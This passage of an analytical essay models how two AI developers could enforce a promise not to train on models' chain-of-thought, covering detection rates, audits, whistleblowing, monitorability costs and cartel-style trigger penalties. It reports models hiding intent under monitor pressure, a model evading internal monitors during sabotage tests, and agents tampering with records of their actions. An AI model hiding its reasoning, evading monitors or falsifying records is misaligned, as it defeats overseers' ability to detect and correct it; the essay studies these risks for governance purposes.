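In the earlier example, growth is 10% a generation under the old design and 20% under the new one, so the gap would be 9% after one generation, 19% after two and 30% after three. If ordinary differences between models can hide any gap below 25%, a rival could not see the change until the third generation. With a new generation every six months, that would take a year and a half.

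Even this is optimistic, because a rival sees only one of the two lines and would have to guess how Birch's models would have developed under the old design. Another contributor to the same exchange expected models to get better at unwritten reasoning in any case, as they grow larger and as developers train them to use fewer words. A steeper trend could therefore appear without any breach.

### What a random check would find

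Inside the company, the same faults can be easy to find. A reviewer could pick training episodes at random and look at exactly what the reward code received. If a share f of all episodes is faulty, the chance that n independent checks include at least one faulty episode is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 100 checks and Anthropic's 8%, the chance of missing the fault is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 checks find the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
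|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

A reviewer might also miss the problem in a faulty episode. Even if that happened half the time, 100 checks would still have a 98% chance of finding a fault present in 8% of episodes. So the larger error probably lasted as long as it did because nobody checked episodes for it in this way, which might have taken only a few hours, and not because it was hard to see.

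The thirty thousand checks needed for the smaller error are too many for a person, but a computer can do them. It can change only the reasoning in a recorded episode and have the episode scored again. If the score changes more than it does when the unaltered episode is rescored, the scoring depends on the reasoning. Episodes from one environment usually share the same reward code, so checking a few from every environment tests more of the reward code than sampling the same number at random from all episodes. The smaller error was concentrated late in the run, so extra checks there would have made it easier to find.

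Sampling episodes requires access to the training records. Alder cannot draw any episodes from Birch's run, so it has no chance of finding a fault in 8% of them this way until someone with access looks on its behalf.

### From a detection rate to a lag

The detection rate is the chance per month that a breach still hidden comes to light. If this rate is constant and equal to r, the chance that a breach is still hidden after t months is

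e^(−rt)

This is the formula behind Gan's calculation of how much monitoring two governments need. The rates below are only examples.

| Detection rate | Hidden after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Half found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a month | 89% | 79% | 62% | 49% | 35 months |
| 5% a month | 74% | 55% | 30% | 17% | 14 months |
| 15% a month | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 1% | 5 months |

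The answer to whether 5% a month is good enough depends on which view of late detection is right. If Alder's response hurts Birch whenever it comes, the lag condition from the optimistic case still applies, with one change. The term δ^L becomes an average over all the dates on which the breach might come out. For a constant detection rate, that average is

r / (r + d)

where d is the monthly rate at which Birch discounts the future, equal to −ln δ / 12. At a yearly discount factor of 0.8, d is about 1.9%. With the original payoffs the average has to be at least 0.5, so r must be at least as large as d. A detection rate of 1.9% a month is enough to deter Birch, even though the average breach would then stay hidden for four and a half years. That is longer than the fixed limit of 3.1 years, because an early discovery costs Birch more than an equally late one saves it.

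If there is also a 50% chance each year that the contest ends for good, Birch's effective discount factor falls to 0.4 and the required detection rate rises to 7.6% a month. If Alder must find the breach within a fixed window to do anything useful about it, a 50% chance of finding it in time requires a detection rate of 5.8% a month for a one-year window and 23% a month for a three-month window. A rate of 5% a month would be enough under optimistic assumptions, but it is below all three of these rates.

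The accidents are very weak evidence of how often outsiders find such faults. Opus 4.6 had been public for about two months at most when Anthropic disclosed its error. If outsiders had been finding such faults at a rate of 15% a month, there would have been a 73% chance that they missed this one for that long. At 5% a month, the chance would have been 90%, so two months without detection is consistent with either rate.

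Counting only the breaches that somebody has found also makes delays look shorter than they are. If a hidden breach has a 5% chance of being found each month, breaches take 20 months to come out on average. But someone who looked back after a year would know of only 45% of them, and those would have taken an average of 5.4 months. Most of the known accidents involve models from 2026, so their delays of weeks and months may be short partly because there has not been time for longer ones.

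A constant rate is also a simplification. If half of all breaches are detected at a rate of 15% a month and the other half at 2%, about 48% are still hidden after a year, and five out of six of those are the kind that is harder to detect. The average detection rate for the remaining breaches has then fallen from 8.5% to about 4% a month, so a breach that has stayed hidden for a year would have a good chance of staying hidden for another. But a new method can expose many old breaches at once, as OpenAI's scan did. This only works if developers still have the scoring code and logs from earlier runs, which is a good reason for an agreement to require them to keep both.

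### What could raise the rate

The staff who carried out a deliberate breach are the people most likely to know about it. If ten people at Birch know about the penalties and each has a 0.5% chance per month of reporting them, the chance of detection through staff reports alone is about 5% a month. If only three know, it is about 1.5%. These estimates assume that each person decides independently, but colleagues may not, because they share an employer and an interest in the company's success.

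An engineer who reported a breach by sending Birch's scoring code straight to Alder would probably violate their contract and reveal trade secrets. A neutral auditor with a duty to protect those secrets would be a safer recipient. The engineer would also need protection against dismissal and lawsuits, because anonymity would not help much when only three people could have written the report.

Existing law may not offer that protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, protects certain employees who work on safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. A broken promise to a competitor might be neither. But the Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Alder and Birch wrote their promise into their frameworks, breaking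 it might become a violation that staff could safely report. The two companies could also promise not to enforce confidentiality agreements against anyone who reports a breach to the auditor.

Staff can report a breach only if they recognise it as one. An engineer working on one environment among many may see that reward code reads the chain of thought and not know that this is forbidden. A clear written rule and a named person responsible for it would help with both accidental and deliberate breaches.

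The more auditors are allowed to read, the more they can raise the detection rate. METR (2026) used non-public evidence from Anthropic to review a risk report on Opus 4.6, so some of the necessary access already exists. However, auditors would need to read a company's scoring code, not just judge its safety argument, to reliably find Birch's penalties. In the earlier example, an audit every six months with a 30% chance of success each time corresponds to a detection rate of 5.9% a month. Rates from independent sources add up, so three potential informants would bring the total to 7.4% a month, and a breach would have a 41% chance of staying hidden for a year.

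Auditors may also help before they have read anything, because a company that must hand over its records has a reason to check them first. Preparing material for METR led Anthropic to find the transcripts that its first scan had missed.

Published tests work more slowly, and mostly reveal symptoms of a breach. Redwood Research suggests a more informative figure: the average difference between scores from graders that can see the reasoning and graders that cannot, divided by the normal spread of scores. Outsiders could use it to see how much of a model's reward had depended on its chain of thought. It would be most useful when a developer had already admitted that graders saw the reasoning, since a developer that denied having such graders would have nothing to publish.

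Later studies can reveal what the first tests missed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoTControl, the test that measures this ability, did not exist yet. Strong control is not evidence of a breach, but the case shows that a trait that directly affects monitoring can go unnoticed in a public model until someone thinks to test for it. Researchers can only run such a test on an old model if the developer keeps the model available.

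The press can be quicker, at least about architecture. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) records that The Information reported on Astra's looped design on 1 September, before the model's release. A penalty in the scoring code is less likely to reach the press, because it involves fewer people and makes a duller story. Rather than depend on leaks about architecture, Redwood Research wants companies to disclose enough for outside scientists to judge whether a design allows latent reasoning or lets copies of a model communicate in a form people can't read.

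### From accidents to deliberate breaches

In some ways a deliberate breach should be easier to find than an accident. At least one person knows about it from the first day, whereas nobody could have reported Anthropic's error before noticing it. A deliberate breach is also meant to have an effect. Birch adds its penalties to make the reasoning shorter and more presentable, so if they work, the reasoning will change. The exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI had no such purpose and may have had no effect, so unsurprisingly the models showed no obvious signs of them. Google's penalty did push the model in a particular direction, and it had a large effect that Google could measure.

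But the accidents became known under conditions that a cheater would not provide. OpenAI built its scan to find out whether anything had gone wrong. Staff at all three companies could discuss the problem openly, and their employers then published it. Birch would not want to search for its own penalties, and it would have strong reasons not to disclose them. An agreement that treated honest mistakes harshly could discourage even innocent developers from looking.

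The second difference seems more important. The public learned of all three training faults from the developer responsible, but a developer that deliberately breached an agreement would not report it. Birch could therefore probably keep its secret for longer than the one to two months that passed between release and disclosure at Anthropic. The detection rate would depend on staff who are willing to speak and auditors who are allowed to read the scoring code. If an agreement provides for neither, Alder would be unwise to count on learning of the breach within a year.

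## What a developer gains before it is found out

In the running example, each year of undetected cheating earns Birch 2 extra points. A real company would gain money, capability and time, and the size of the gain would depend on how much the company would have to give up to keep a model's reasoning readable.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured a trade-off called the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by up to a factor of 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared how well monitors could predict the behaviour of equally capable models.

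A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small one was easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make its system easier to monitor by deploying the smaller model, but each answer would take more computing power and capability would be slightly lower. OpenAI showed this trade-off on a chart but did not give a single figure for it. It trained each model only once, tested capability on tasks similar to those used in training, and ignored the extra time users would wait.

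Birch instead keeps the same model and saves tokens by penalising long reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* measured the effect of such a penalty on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On difficult science questions, the model's monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Further training then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving. A developer might therefore keep most of the saving while reducing monitorability less.

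Birch's other penalty, for embarrassing reasoning, may be beneficial if it is light. *CoT Monitoring* describes OpenAI's experiments of March 2025, in which light pressure from a monitor made models both more capable and better aligned. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating and hid their intent. The tax in this case is the improvement that a developer forgoes by leaving the reasoning alone. This improvement is hard to forgo because developers cannot easily tell when light pressure has become too strong.

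Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also have little effect on its performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test in which a small model earned a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly.

### How much latent reasoning might save

Estimates for latent reasoning vary much more. Looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times, save 50% to 90% of computing power in the studies that Kahn cites, but far less in experiments that control for cost.

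*SMELT* (2026) explains one reason for the difference. A looped model that runs 12 layers twice stores half as many weights as a 24-layer model but does about the same amount of computation. Comparing models of equal size can therefore make looping look efficient when the looped model has only done more computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held computation fixed and found that looped models performed worse. Their looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. *SMELT* also held the total number of parameters fixed, using a design that activates only part of the model for each token, and found that looping saved 6.8% to 18% of training compute.

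Another approach feeds a model's internal state from one token into its processing of the next. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that a billion-parameter model using this approach could match or approach ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a factor of 1.38 for a somewhat larger model. Both methods need extra passes through the model late in training, roughly 25% to 28% more in total. Allowing for those passes, they save about 15% and 9% of training compute respectively, close to the range in *SMELT*.

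Replacing written reasoning with latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's internal states, could save more when the model is in use. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter latent-reasoning model that scored within one point of written reasoning on school mathematics and reasoned 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. Earlier latent methods had fallen behind written reasoning in models above a billion parameters. The researchers could also recover most of the expected steps from the model's internal states, so latent reasoning need not be completely unreadable.

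All these models are tiny by frontier standards, and Davies and Bearman note that no frontier model is confirmed to use latent reasoning. The tax at the frontier could be close to zero or very large. To see what the range means for a race, suppose that developers' computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario. A saving in training compute then gives a developer the same advantage as a head start:

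| Training compute saved | Equivalent head start |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months |
| 18% | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 90% | 20 months |

If the tax on keeping models monitorable is low, Delaney and colleagues think companies could do so through voluntary commitments. A higher tax calls for domestic law, because companies would gain too much by breaking a promise. If domestic rules would push frontier development abroad, governments would need an international agreement. Alder and Birch's private promise therefore makes most sense when the tax is low.

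### Cost, capability and time

The theory treats Birch's gain as one number, but lower costs, a more capable model and an earlier release respond differently to discovery.

Lower costs help Birch as long as it sells the model. Kahn reports that many business customers are complaining about the price of frontier AI, so a cheaper model could attract them quickly. When Alder finds out, it can penalise long reasoning in its own next training run and cut its prices too. Birch then loses its price advantage but keeps the profits it has already made. Its costs stay low unless the agreement makes it withdraw the model.

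Birch could instead spend the saving on a more capable model. After the breach is discovered, Birch would keep that advantage at least until Alder had trained a model to match it. Birch would also keep the results of the research its staff had done with the better model.

A developer may be able to increase a looped model's capability after release. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the number of loops as something a company could increase under competitive pressure. If so, an inspection at launch would understate the eventual gain. It is unclear how many loops would be useful, since the largest published looped model runs its layers only twice.

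An earlier release is the one gain that discovery cannot reverse. Suppose producing practice attempts takes 60% of a five-month training run, and Birch's penalty makes those attempts 40% shorter. The run finishes about five weeks early. If Alder learns of the breach a year later, Birch has already had those five weeks alone in the market.

### What makes the gain last

The effects of Birch's breach may carry over to its next model, much as transcripts from earlier models influenced Claude Mythos Preview. If Birch trains its second model on the first one's short, tidy reasoning, the second model may reason in the same style even though its own training doesn't penalise long or embarrassing thoughts. An auditor who read only the second model's scoring code would find nothing wrong.

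Removing the penalties therefore might not end Birch's gain. To undo the breach fully, Birch would have to discard the first model's outputs and perhaps retrain every model that learned from them. Birch would resist this more strongly with each new generation of models. An agreement could address this by covering training data as well as scoring rules, and by requiring developers to record which model produced which data.

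Alder could even pick up the same style by training on text from Birch's model, without breaking any promise itself. This kind of copying, called distillation, would also help Alder catch up. Kahn points out that hiding part of a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, so a breach that moves reasoning out of the text may protect the advantage it creates.

Customers can prolong the gain too. Some will have built products around Birch's model and will stay after Alder matches its price, while those who came only for the price will probably leave. Suppose the customers who stay are worth 1 point to Birch in the first year after Alder responds, and half of those still with Birch leave each year. With a discount factor of 0.8, the longest lag at which the agreement holds falls from 3.1 years to 2.7. If they all stay for good, it falls to 1.8 years.

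### What makes it fade

A lead over rivals is often smaller than the excitement around a new model suggests. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, called GPT-6 Astra the best model he had used, but noted that it was not far ahead on independent indexes that combine many tasks. The improvement on a single test could be much larger, as on a set of logic puzzles where Astra scored 99.9% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. Raschka thinks better training methods and data explain most of Astra's success, and that looping, if Astra uses it, helped only a little. Ordinary progress of that kind can outweigh a small monitorability tax, so an honest developer might overtake one that is cheating without noticing the breach.

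New designs also spread quickly. Wang and colleagues published their design in August 2026, and by 3 December Xiong and colleagues had a method that beat it at all three model sizes they tested. A company that gained an advantage from a published design could expect rivals to have something as good within months, at least if they were free to use such designs. Alder cannot use them without breaking its promise. Birch's penalty on long reasoning needs no secret knowledge, and Alder could copy it in one training run.

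When competitors catch up quickly, each breach is less valuable, but a late response is also weaker. If Alder's ordinary progress erases Birch's lead in six months and the breach is discovered after 18, Alder has no lead left to take away. Alder's threat to respond can then deter Birch only by putting at risk the gains Birch expects from its later models. That would deter a developer that plans to cheat for years much more than one that needs a single successful launch.

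### The risk to the cheater

Birch's penalties also endanger Birch itself, because its staff use a new model before anyone else and often give it access to the company's code and computers. A model that schemes without revealing it in its reasoning would have its first opportunity to do harm inside the company.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began inside OpenAI's own test environment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. A developer that had spoiled its models' chains of thought would find it harder to stop or investigate an attack. The agents also tampered with the records of their actions. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's warning that extensive latent reasoning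 would have made it much easier for the agents to construct an elaborate false account.

Suppose Birch sees a 5% chance each year that its penalties will lead to an incident costing it 20 points. The expected cost is 1 point a year, which lowers the payoff from cheating alone from 5 to 4. With the other payoffs unchanged, the lag condition becomes

0.8^L ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

The longest tolerable lag rises from 3.1 years to 4.9. The constant detection rate needed to deter Birch falls from 1.9% a month to 0.9%. The private risk can also offset gains that outlast Alder's response:

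| Advantage left after Alder responds | Tolerable lag with no private risk | With a private risk of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 1 point a year, halving each year | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 point a year for good | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |

This calculation includes the risk only while Birch cheats alone. If the danger comes from the penalties themselves, it continues after Alder responds, and Alder faces it too once it adds its own penalties. Both developers would then get 0 instead of 1 when both skip the practice. That hurts Birch more and raises the limit in the first row to 6.2 years. But Alder would also get 0 by continuing to comply, so it would no longer have a clear reason to carry out its threat.

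A moderate private risk, such as 1.5, would be worse for the agreement because it can weaken the threat of retaliation without being large enough to deter cheating. Birch would still gain by cheating alone, getting 3.5 instead of 3, but Alder would lose half a point by cheating in response and so might put up with the breach. Once the risk exceeds 2, Birch does better to comply whatever Alder does, and the agreement hardly needs enforcement.

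Birch will also count only the harm it expects to bear. It will care about damage to another company only if that damage leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers for Birch. It may underestimate even the danger to itself, because the penalties will make its monitors raise fewer alarms.

Astra shows how hard this risk is to judge. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Yet it received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned, and it may well be right, since being harder to monitor does not by itself make a model scheme. But if the flags depended partly on the model's written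 reasoning, some of the improvement could reflect what Astra left out. If Birch mistook such omissions for better alignment and valued a true risk of 1 at only 0.5, the tolerable lag would be 3.8 years instead of 4.9.

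## Setting trigger thresholds, penalties and grace periods

Suppose a yearly test gives Birch's new model a poor monitorability score. Birch may have broken its promise by penalising the model's reasoning, or the score may have dropped because of a new design, a longer run of reinforcement learning or chance. Alder will often punish a partner that kept its promise if it retaliates after every poor score, but if it waits for proof, Birch can cheat for years. So the two developers must agree in advance what score triggers a response, how long the response lasts, and whether the accused developer gets time to explain the score or fix the problem. Economists worked out the basic trade-off in the 1980s by studying cartels.

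### Punishing firms that did not cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that sell the same product and agree to produce less of it to keep the price high. Each firm knows the market price and its own output, but not its rivals' output. The price depends on total output and on demand, which shifts at random and which no firm observes directly. A low price can therefore mean that a rival secretly overproduced or that demand fell.

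The firms agree on a trigger price and start by producing the restricted amounts. If the market price falls below the trigger, they switch to the amounts they would produce without an agreement. They do this for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does, and then return to restricted output until the price next falls below the trigger.

A firm that overproduces earns more immediately, but it also lowers the price slightly, which makes an episode of low profits more likely. The plan works when the profit from producing slightly more equals the added probability of an episode multiplied by what an episode would cost the firm.

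When that condition holds for every firm, none of them cheats, and they all know it. They therefore know that a price below the trigger was caused by weak demand, but they carry out the punishment anyway. If they didn't, no firm would have reason to fear a low price, and overproducing would be profitable from then on. During the punishment, no firm gains by cutting its output alone, because each is already producing its most profitable amount given what the others produce.

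In Green and Porter's numerical example, a trade association reports the price every week, the chance of a price below the trigger is 2.5% a week, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average and then compete for ten, so they spend a fifth of their time punishing one another although none of them has cheated. In this model such price wars hold the cartel together, though economists had often read them as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. By the same reasoning, an outsider who saw Alder and Birch suspend their agreement every few years could not conclude that it had failed.

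Some of Green and Porter's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. They assume a stable industry in which firms cannot single out a suspected cheater, so every punishment falls on everyone. A test of Birch's AI model can identify Birch as the suspect, so the penalty need not fall on everyone. But the two developers would still need a signal they both see, such as an auditor's report, or they could disagree about whether a punishment was under way.

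### The condition for late and noisy evidence

The same reasoning applies when evidence arrives late. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the running example simplifies the arithmetic without changing the incentives. A year in which both comply is then worth c = 2 to Birch, a year in which only Birch cheats is worth t = 4, and a year of punishment is worth 0.

Each round lasts as long as the observation lag, so the test result for one round arrives just before the next begins. β is the discount factor over one round, q is the chance of a false alarm in a round when Birch complied, and d is the chance that the test flags a round in which Birch cheated. After a flag, both developers skip the practice for T rounds and then resume it. To keep the example simple, only Birch's training is in doubt.

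Let v be Birch's average payoff per round under the agreement, with later rounds discounted. Birch gets c in the present round. The agreement then continues with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it resumes only after T rounds at 0:

v = (1 − β)c + β[(1 − q)v + qβ^T v]

Solving for v gives

v = (1 − β)c / (1 − β(1 − q) − qβ^(T+1))

Apart from notation, this is Green and Porter's formula for what a cartel is worth to a member, with the punishment payoff set to 0.

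If Birch cheats for one round, t replaces c and d replaces q in the first equation. Complying is at least as good when

(1 − β)(t − c) ≤ β(d − q)(1 − β^T)v

The left-hand side is the gain from one round of cheating. The right-hand side is the extra chance of a penalty multiplied by what the penalty takes away. Only the difference between d and q deters Birch, because Birch risks a false alarm even when it complies. The condition only needs to cover a single round, because if one round of cheating never benefits Birch, several rounds don't either.

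Substituting for v and rearranging gives the lowest detection chance that deters:

d ≥ q × t/c + [(t − c)/c] × (1 − β) / [β(1 − β^T)]

In the example t/c is 2, so each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection chance by two points. One point offsets the risk of a false alarm that Birch faces even if it complies. The other is needed because false alarms interrupt the agreement, which leaves Birch with less to lose if it is caught breaching.

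The table uses a yearly discount factor of 0.8 and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round. β is therefore 0.8 with a one-year lag and 0.64 with a two-year lag. The penalty need not last a whole number of rounds, because β^T is the discount over the penalty's length.

| Length of penalty | Detection chance needed, one-year lag | Detection chance needed, two-year lag | Average payoff v, one-year lag |
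|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 1.92 |
| 2 years | 79% | Cannot deter | 1.87 |
| 3 years | 61% | Cannot deter | 1.82 |
| 5 years | 47% | 94% | 1.76 |
| Permanent | 35% | 66% | 1.67 |

A one-year penalty doesn't deter Birch from cheating, even if the test catches every breach. Birch loses about 1.9 points, but the loss comes a year late, so at the time of the decision it is worth only about 1.5 points, less than the 2 points Birch can gain by cheating.

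Longer penalties can deter breaches with weaker evidence, but they make false alarms more damaging, as the last column shows. Under a permanent penalty, the agreement has only a 60% chance of surviving its first ten years even if nobody breaks it, because a single false alarm ends it. With no false alarms and certain detection, the condition reduces to the earlier limit of 3.1 years on the detection lag. With false alarms at 5% a round, the longest tolerable lag is 2.9 years, and only if the test never misses a breach and the penalty is permanent.

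### Where to put the threshold

The developers can choose the threshold, but that choice sets both d and q. A strict threshold, which only a very low score crosses, produces few false alarms but misses many breaches. Suppose an honest model's score varies from year to year along a bell curve, and Birch's penalties would lower the score by two standard deviations. With a one-year lag, the thresholds compare as follows.

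| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of flagging Birch's penalties | Needed with a three-year penalty | Needed with a permanent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 53% | 27% |
| 5% | 64% | 61% | 35% |
| 10% | 76% | 71% | 45% |
| 20% | 88% | 91% | 65% |

With a three-year penalty, only the two middle thresholds deter Birch from breaching the agreement. The test misses too many breaches at 1%, and at 20% false alarms remove so much of the agreement's value that Birch would lose too little by breaching it.

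The strictest threshold works if the penalty is permanent, and it gives Birch an average payoff of 1.92, compared with 1.82 for the 5% threshold with a three-year penalty. It does better because very poor scores are stronger evidence of a breach. A score in the worst 1% is 37 times as likely after a breach as after an honest year, compared with about 13 times for a score in the worst 5%. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti established the general point for cartels in 1986. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly usually wastes value because of the range's "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior".

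That is an argument for rare and severe penalties, but it depends on knowing how often an honest developer would get a terrible score. Developers have published monitorability scores for only a few generations of models, which is too short a record to tell a 1% false-alarm rate from a 5% one. If the true rate were 5%, the permanent penalty would leave Birch with 1.67, less than a three-year penalty would. Two companies that had suspended an agreement by mistake would also be tempted to revive it early, and if Birch expected that, it would take the threat of a permanent penalty less seriously.

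In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2012) had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed their intended moves, so a defection could be an accident. When cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's replication atlas entry of the same name lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded. Ignoring a first defection amounts to a strict threshold, so the participants and the theory agree on that point, but they differ on how long to punish.

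The developers could also make the promise less demanding. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) shows that a cartel that sets its trigger price and punishment length optimally will usually produce more than the amount that maximises joint profit. The firms give up some profit in good times because a smaller restriction is less tempting to break. The optimal output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes noisier or more firms join. Suppose Alder and Birch agreed to allow a mild penalty on length in training, which lowered the value of cooperation from 2 to 1.8 and halved the gain from cheating to 1. With a three-year punishment and 5% false alarms, the required detection chance would fall from 61% to 36%. The agreement would be worthwhile only if a mild penalty on length did little harm to monitoring, and whether it does is a technical question.

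### Holding results back

An auditor that tests Birch's model every year can choose when to report. Pearce and colleagues found that when players are very patient, reporting noisy evidence faster makes cooperation harder, and so does shortening the time for which each player is committed to an action.

A strategy from Obara and Bhaskar shows how holding back test results can help. Their payoffs are 1 for a round of cooperation and 0.5 more for a round of cheating. Suppose a test gives a bad result after 20% of honest rounds and 40% of dishonest ones. If the auditor reports every round, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 20 percentage points, so the punishment must reduce the developer's payoff by 2.5 to cancel the gain. An honest developer is punished after 20% of rounds and loses an average of 0.5 a round.

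If the auditor instead keeps the results for three rounds and calls for punishment only when all three are bad, an honest developer faces punishment 0.8% of the time, and one that cheats in a single round faces it 1.6% of the time. Cheating once raises the chance of punishment by 0.8 percentage points, so the penalty must now be 62.5 for cheating to add 0.5 to the developer's expected loss. An honest developer's expected loss is again 0.5, but that now covers three rounds, or about 0.17 a round, because the same threat deters cheating in all three.

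The results must stay secret until all three rounds are over. If Birch learned, perhaps from a friendly auditor, that its first test had gone well, it would know that its three results could no longer all be bad, and it could cheat in the next two rounds at no risk.

Random lags hurt because some results arrive early and cut the pooling short. Obara and Bhaskar's formula depends on the average wait until the first result from any round. With a steady lag of one round, that wait is one round. If each result is equally likely to arrive at once or after two rounds, the average lag is still one round, but the average wait for the first result is only 0.75 rounds, because a quick result from a later round can arrive before a slow one from an earlier round. An auditor that pools results should therefore publish on a fixed date, even when it finishes early.

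These benefits depend on the players being very patient. At a discount factor of 0.8, all future years of an agreement that yields 1 a year are worth 5 today, so no punishment can impose a loss of 62.5. Birch could lose 2.5, so reporting every year might deter it where pooling over three years would not.

According to *Dynamic Games with Information Lag* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2010), delay often improves efficiency when monitoring is imperfect but never does when it is perfect. An auditor therefore has some reason to delay releasing a noisy test score, but none to delay releasing direct evidence, such as scoring code that contains a forbidden penalty.

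Recent theory also gives less reason to expect pooling to benefit patient players. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, compared games in which everyone sees each signal with games in which a mediator keeps the signals private. They found that secrecy gains little when players are patient and the evidence can distinguish one player's cheating from another's. Pooling makes the evidence more accurate, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments. Large punishments are harder to carry out by transferring future benefits between players, so the players have to destroy more of those benefits, and this loss roughly cancels the gain from accuracy. Pearce and colleagues reached the opposite result because the evidence in their partnership does not show who cheated, which rules out such transfers. An auditor that tests each developer's model separately is closer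 to Sugaya and Wolitzky's case.

### What a grace period adds to the lag

A grace period can serve different purposes. Before anyone has decided that Birch cheated, Alder might keep complying while the auditor runs another test to get better evidence. In the delayed-response strategies of Fudenberg and colleagues, players wait in this way until nearly every signal has arrived. After a finding of a breach, Birch might get a fixed time to fix it. A developer that reports its own breach before anyone else notices might get leniency, which reduces the penalty but need not postpone anything.

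Both the wait and the repair period lengthen the lag if Birch keeps selling its model in the meantime. With discovery after one year and a 5% chance of a false alarm, extra time has this effect:

| Extra time before the penalty | Detection chance needed, three-year penalty | Detection chance needed, permanent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 35% |
| 3 months | 76% | 42% |
| 6 months | 91% | 50% |
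| 12 months | Cannot deter | 66% |

Waiting for more evidence can still be worthwhile because it also raises the chance of detection. Suppose the auditor runs a second, independent test and averages the two scores. If the threshold still allows 5% false alarms, the chance of flagging Birch's penalties rises from 64% to 88%. With a three-year penalty, a second test that takes three months strengthens the agreement, because 88% is above the 76% required. If the test takes six months, the requirement rises to 91%, and 88% is no longer enough to deter a breach.

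In Gan's model of two governments on pause, a grace period would shorten the response window by its own length. The follower's catch-up time is 12 months at the start, and the governments need a window of at least 6.89 months, so the total delay between a finding and the response could be at most about five months. That limit would fall to about seven weeks a year into the pause, and to less than one week after 18 months. A grace period written into such an agreement would have to shrink as computing power grew.

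The table is too generous for a repair period because it assumes that the penalty follows even if the repair succeeds. If a successful repair cancels the penalty, Birch risks nothing by cheating. It earns 2 extra points a year until discovery and during the repair, then returns to an agreement that is still in force.

A grace period shortens the longest tolerable lag by less if Birch must surrender its gain from the breach. In the simplest case, with certain discovery, no false alarms and a permanent penalty, the limit is 3.1 years without a grace period. A six-month grace period reduces it to 2.6 years if Birch keeps everything it earns in those months, or to 2.9 years if Birch hands over its extra profit from the breach as the money comes in. If Birch withdraws the model and earns no more than it would under punishment, the limit stays at 3.1 years.

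Withdrawal is hard on a developer that did nothing wrong, and a 5% false-alarm rate means some innocent developers will face it. A gentler arrangement would have Birch pay the disputed profit into a neutral account when it is accused and get the money back if the auditor clears Birch. That profit would be difficult to estimate when a breach has made a model slightly cheaper to run and its output slightly more pleasant to read.

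### Why repair takes so long

Deleting a penalty from the scoring code takes minutes, but doing so does not repair a model already trained with that penalty. Birch added its penalties with four months of training left. To undo their effects, it would have to return to the last copy of the model saved before the change, repeat those four months of training, and then spend about two more months on internal testing. Without such a copy, it would have to restart training from the beginning.

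A repair period of six months is therefore close to the minimum if Birch really retrains, and the table shows how that affects deterrence. Further training on the finished model would be quicker, but in the experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, it only partly restored the monitorability lost to a length penalty.

The agreement could give Birch a few days to remove the penalties from current training, a few weeks to give the auditor its records, and as long as it needs to produce a clean model, provided that it gives up the profit from the old one until then. Giving up that profit would encourage Birch to retrain quickly, since it would no longer gain from delay.

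### Leniency for developers that report themselves

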